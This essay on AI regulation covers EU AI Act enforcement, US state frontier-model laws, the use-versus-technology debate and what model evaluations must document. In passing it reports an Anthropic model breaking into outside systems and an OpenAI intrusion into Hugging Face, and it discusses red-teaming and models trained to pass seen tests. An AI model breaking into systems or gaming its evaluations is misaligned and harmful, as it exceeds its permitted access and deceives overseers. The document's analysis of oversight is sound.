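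The rules based on a system's purpose, which made up most of the 2021 draft, therefore do not apply yet, while the rules for general-purpose models already do. The EU says it delayed the purpose-based rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The legal duty to investigate general-purpose models came first, even though it is harder to say what makes such a model safe than what makes a CV sorter fair.

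The Omnibus did not change the computing threshold. Under its new procedure for codes of practice, the Commission publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate instead of approving it through a formal legal act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes a larger role for the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's sale, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties.

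It is less certain whether the Office can examine the answers properly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their official contact point, according to a Chinese news report (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

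### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before releasing a large model, whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it did not consider whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting.

Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism, based on the framing trap. A developer that tests a model before release cannot observe how companies will build it into products or how people will use those products. The bill called for a judgement about harm, but developers could at best supply evidence about capability.

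The criticism is fair, but such an assessment can still be useful. If a developer finds that its model reliably completes most steps of a dangerous task, it knows enough to add safeguards, even if it can't predict how many people would misuse the model. A finding that the model is *not* reasonably capable of critical harm is different, because it sets an upper bound on the harm the model can cause.

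California's next law, SB 53, requires developers to give an account of their own practices, which every developer can do. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

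New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

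A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, and makes it harder for the company to quietly lower its standards when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. But the company writes the framework, so it can comply by promising a weak test and passing it. Audits could help, but they will add much less if auditors can only confirm that the company followed its own plan, without questioning the tests themselves.

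The reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January, and neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have shortened that seven-month delay. For incidents like this, requiring companies to search their records would achieve more than shortening the deadline.

### The case for regulating uses and consequences

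Wang and colleagues think lawmakers should usually regulate how people use a general-purpose model rather than the model itself, mainly because its uses have no common danger. An employer who uses one to choose staff might discriminate, a lawyer who uses one to draft a document might include invented facts or leak a client's secrets, and a parent who uses one to write a bedtime story might get unsuitable content. A rule that covers every use can address only what all the uses share, such as the model's size, and so is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

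Rules about a technology also encourage companies to switch to a different technology with the same effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA methods. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops had the commercial traits the producers wanted and may have carried equal or greater risks. A developer could similarly respond to a computing threshold by finding a method that needs less computation.

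Regulating consequences is difficult too, because a court has to decide who is responsible. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and developers can't foresee many uses of a general-purpose model. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes people plan over the phone. American product law has a rule for suppliers of parts, but it assumes the part remains distinct from the finished product. Once another company has fine-tuned a model, it is hard to tell how much that company and the original developer each contributed to a bad answer.

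Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility. A few companies control the models that everyone else builds on, and those companies can change the models in ways their customers can't. Wang and colleagues accept rules about the technology itself when three conditions hold:

1. Rules about uses and consequences demonstrably cannot deal with the risk in practice.
2. The harm is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology or the way people have configured it.
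3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

One of their examples is fake sexual images of real people. The harm is immediate, easy to cause, and hard to undo once the images spread. They suggest that lawmakers could require image generators to have filters. The EU's new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, comes close to this. It covers systems that a company intends for making such images, as well as any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures.

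The second part is a promising way to write a rule for a general-purpose system because it matches the evidence investigators can collect. A tester who repeatedly gets a forbidden image out of a product has shown that the outcome is reproducible. Under the European Union's regulation, the provider does not have to prove that no prompt could ever produce such an image. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent these images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The rule also takes misuse into account, including foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. Regulators still have to decide what "sufficiently" means, which depends partly on failure rates.

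This approach depends on someone knowing what the forbidden result looks like. Lawmakers could describe a fake sexual image in advance, but they can't write a similar rule for a harm that nobody has imagined.

### Harms that cannot wait for a known use

The opposing view is that some harms are too serious for the law to address only after they happen. A court can order compensation for someone who lost a job unfairly, but no penalty can undo a pandemic. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can keep their copies whatever a court later decides. On this view, a regulator has to act while only the developer has the parameters, even if nobody can yet describe the use that will cause the harm.

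Wang and colleagues largely accept this for catastrophic risks. They compare these risks to those of nuclear power, where governments control materials and operating procedures in detail instead of waiting for a meltdown. They also recognise that a computing threshold is easy to verify and applies before release. Catastrophes have little or no history from which to estimate a probability, so demanding precise evidence could delay action indefinitely.

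But the same lack of evidence could justify almost any restriction, so their second condition requires that the harm be plausible. The result of the laboratory trial with novices is too uncertain either to show that current models would enable an attack or to dismiss the possibility. Given such evidence, precautions that impose little burden and can later be relaxed are easier to defend than a permanent ban.

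Regulators also have options outside the model. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that runs from a person's intention, through an idea and a genetic sequence, to a living organism that the person must grow, test and release. Each stage has obstacles, such as lack of knowledge, the cost of equipment or controls on biological materials. They propose that regulators list these obstacles, work out which ones existing laws rely on, and ask whether AI weakens them. A model might combine several stages into one, suggest uncontrolled substitutes for controlled materials, or speed up the work.

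A good chat model could undermine a law that relies on dangerous knowledge being hard to find. A law that makes suppliers check orders for dangerous genetic material is less vulnerable, because the buyer still needs the material. The check also works whichever model the buyer used, including one that nobody tested. It fails if a model helps the buyer find a supplier or a material that the law does not cover, so the check reduces but does not remove the need for an upper bound on the model's abilities.

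### What an investigation has to supply

If a developer told a regulator that its new model "is safe for biology", the regulator could not test that claim, because no particular result would contradict it. Making it testable requires several kinds of information.

The developer first has to name a capability and a harm. The capability might be giving a novice a usable procedure for a particular kind of laboratory work, and the harm might be an outbreak that the novice could not otherwise have caused. The benchmark card that Jo and Wilson proposed would help the developer name the capability. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion show how a law can define a harm. A correct answer about a virus injures nobody by itself, so the developer also has to explain how the capability would lead to the harm.

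The regulator then needs to know how hard the testers tried. A report should give the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and any further training, and say whether the developer switched off the model's refusals. McFadyen and colleagues showed that a larger budget alone can raise a score, so without these details a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

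Results also need a statement of uncertainty. A report of no failures should give the number of independent trials and say where the test queries came from, so that others can use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the testers chose their prompts to provoke failures, they should describe how they searched instead.

Regulators should see tests of both the model and the product people will use, including its filters, instructions and tools. The FDA's discussion paper on medical devices takes this approach. In the EU, the AI Office's larger role makes this easier, since the office can now examine both a chat product and its underlying model when the same company built both. Products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, are an exception.

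Outsiders need enough access to check the developer's work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when it evaluates a model, demand the source code, the parameters, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

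The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect independence but could disqualify many of the most experienced testers, because developers are their main customers. The Commission may find this trade-off difficult because its own staff is small.

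Evidence gathered before a model's release soon becomes incomplete. According to an explanatory passage in Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. Developers therefore need to monitor real use, and regulators need sources other than the developers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post.

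Finally, someone has to repeat the tests when the product changes. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa passed a trial and later gained a feature that the trial had not covered. Under the European Union's regulation, an older high-risk system will lose its exemption from the new rules if its design changes significantly. The Commission can also reopen a closed case against a developer when the systemic risks of its model change significantly. Both rules leave room for argument about what counts as significant. A new tool or a change to the standing instructions can matter as much as further training. Developers would therefore do well to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and add new ones when the product gains an ability.

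The developer's statement might then read as follows (the numbers are invented). The 1 March version, with filters on and web search available, gave no usable procedure in response to 3,000 independent requests from real biology conversations. The failure rate for such requests is therefore below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Two outside teams with full access each spent 200 hours trying to obtain a procedure, using methods they describe, and failed. A regulator could check every part of this statement, but it would not prove that a third team would fail.

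### Five proposals from 2022

Some of these aims appeared in a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which ended with five proposals for making large models safer. By December 2026, the results were mixed.

Red-teaming has advanced furthest. In 2022 they called on developers to set up internal red teams, publish their methods and pay outsiders who found repeatable ways to break a model. They also thought a market for red-teaming services might develop, and companies such as Irregular now sell test exercises to several developers. EU law now requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models. The misconfigured exercises of 2026 show that testers need supervision too.

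They also proposed new forms of governance, starting with voluntary good practice that governments would later turn into standards and laws. Much of this has happened. Developers now publish frameworks for managing risks, although the International AI Safety Report noted that most such efforts were still voluntary. Enforcement in the EU and the laws in New York and Illinois came after that report. Their proposal to give civil society or academics a say in whether a company releases a model has made less progress. None of the laws described here requires it, although the Commission can now keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases.

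Their third proposal was for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for new abilities instead of measuring known ones. Researchers now have free software for running evaluations, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute. Automated red-teaming searches for failures, and systems like Clio search for unexpected uses. Even so, the International AI Safety Report found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in real use.

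The fourth was to give universities and governments enough computing power to study large models themselves. Ganguli and colleagues noted that training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, cost $5 billion. They suggested national computing services for researchers, and the United States started a pilot in January 2024. But the cost of training an advanced model kept rising, and outside researchers mostly study the leading models on the developers' terms. The EU's access powers are a partial substitute, since an evaluator who has a model's parameters does not have to train a similar one. However, these powers give a right of access only to the Commission and its experts, not to other scientists.

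Finally, Ganguli and colleagues proposed finding out how often abrupt jumps in ability occur, on what kinds of task, why they occur, and whether any early sign predicts them. Research on scoring has since explained some of the jumps, but nobody has found an early sign that works across tasks. Ganguli and colleagues hoped that researchers might find one by working out what computations a model performs internally, but no law yet requires developers to provide evidence of that kind.
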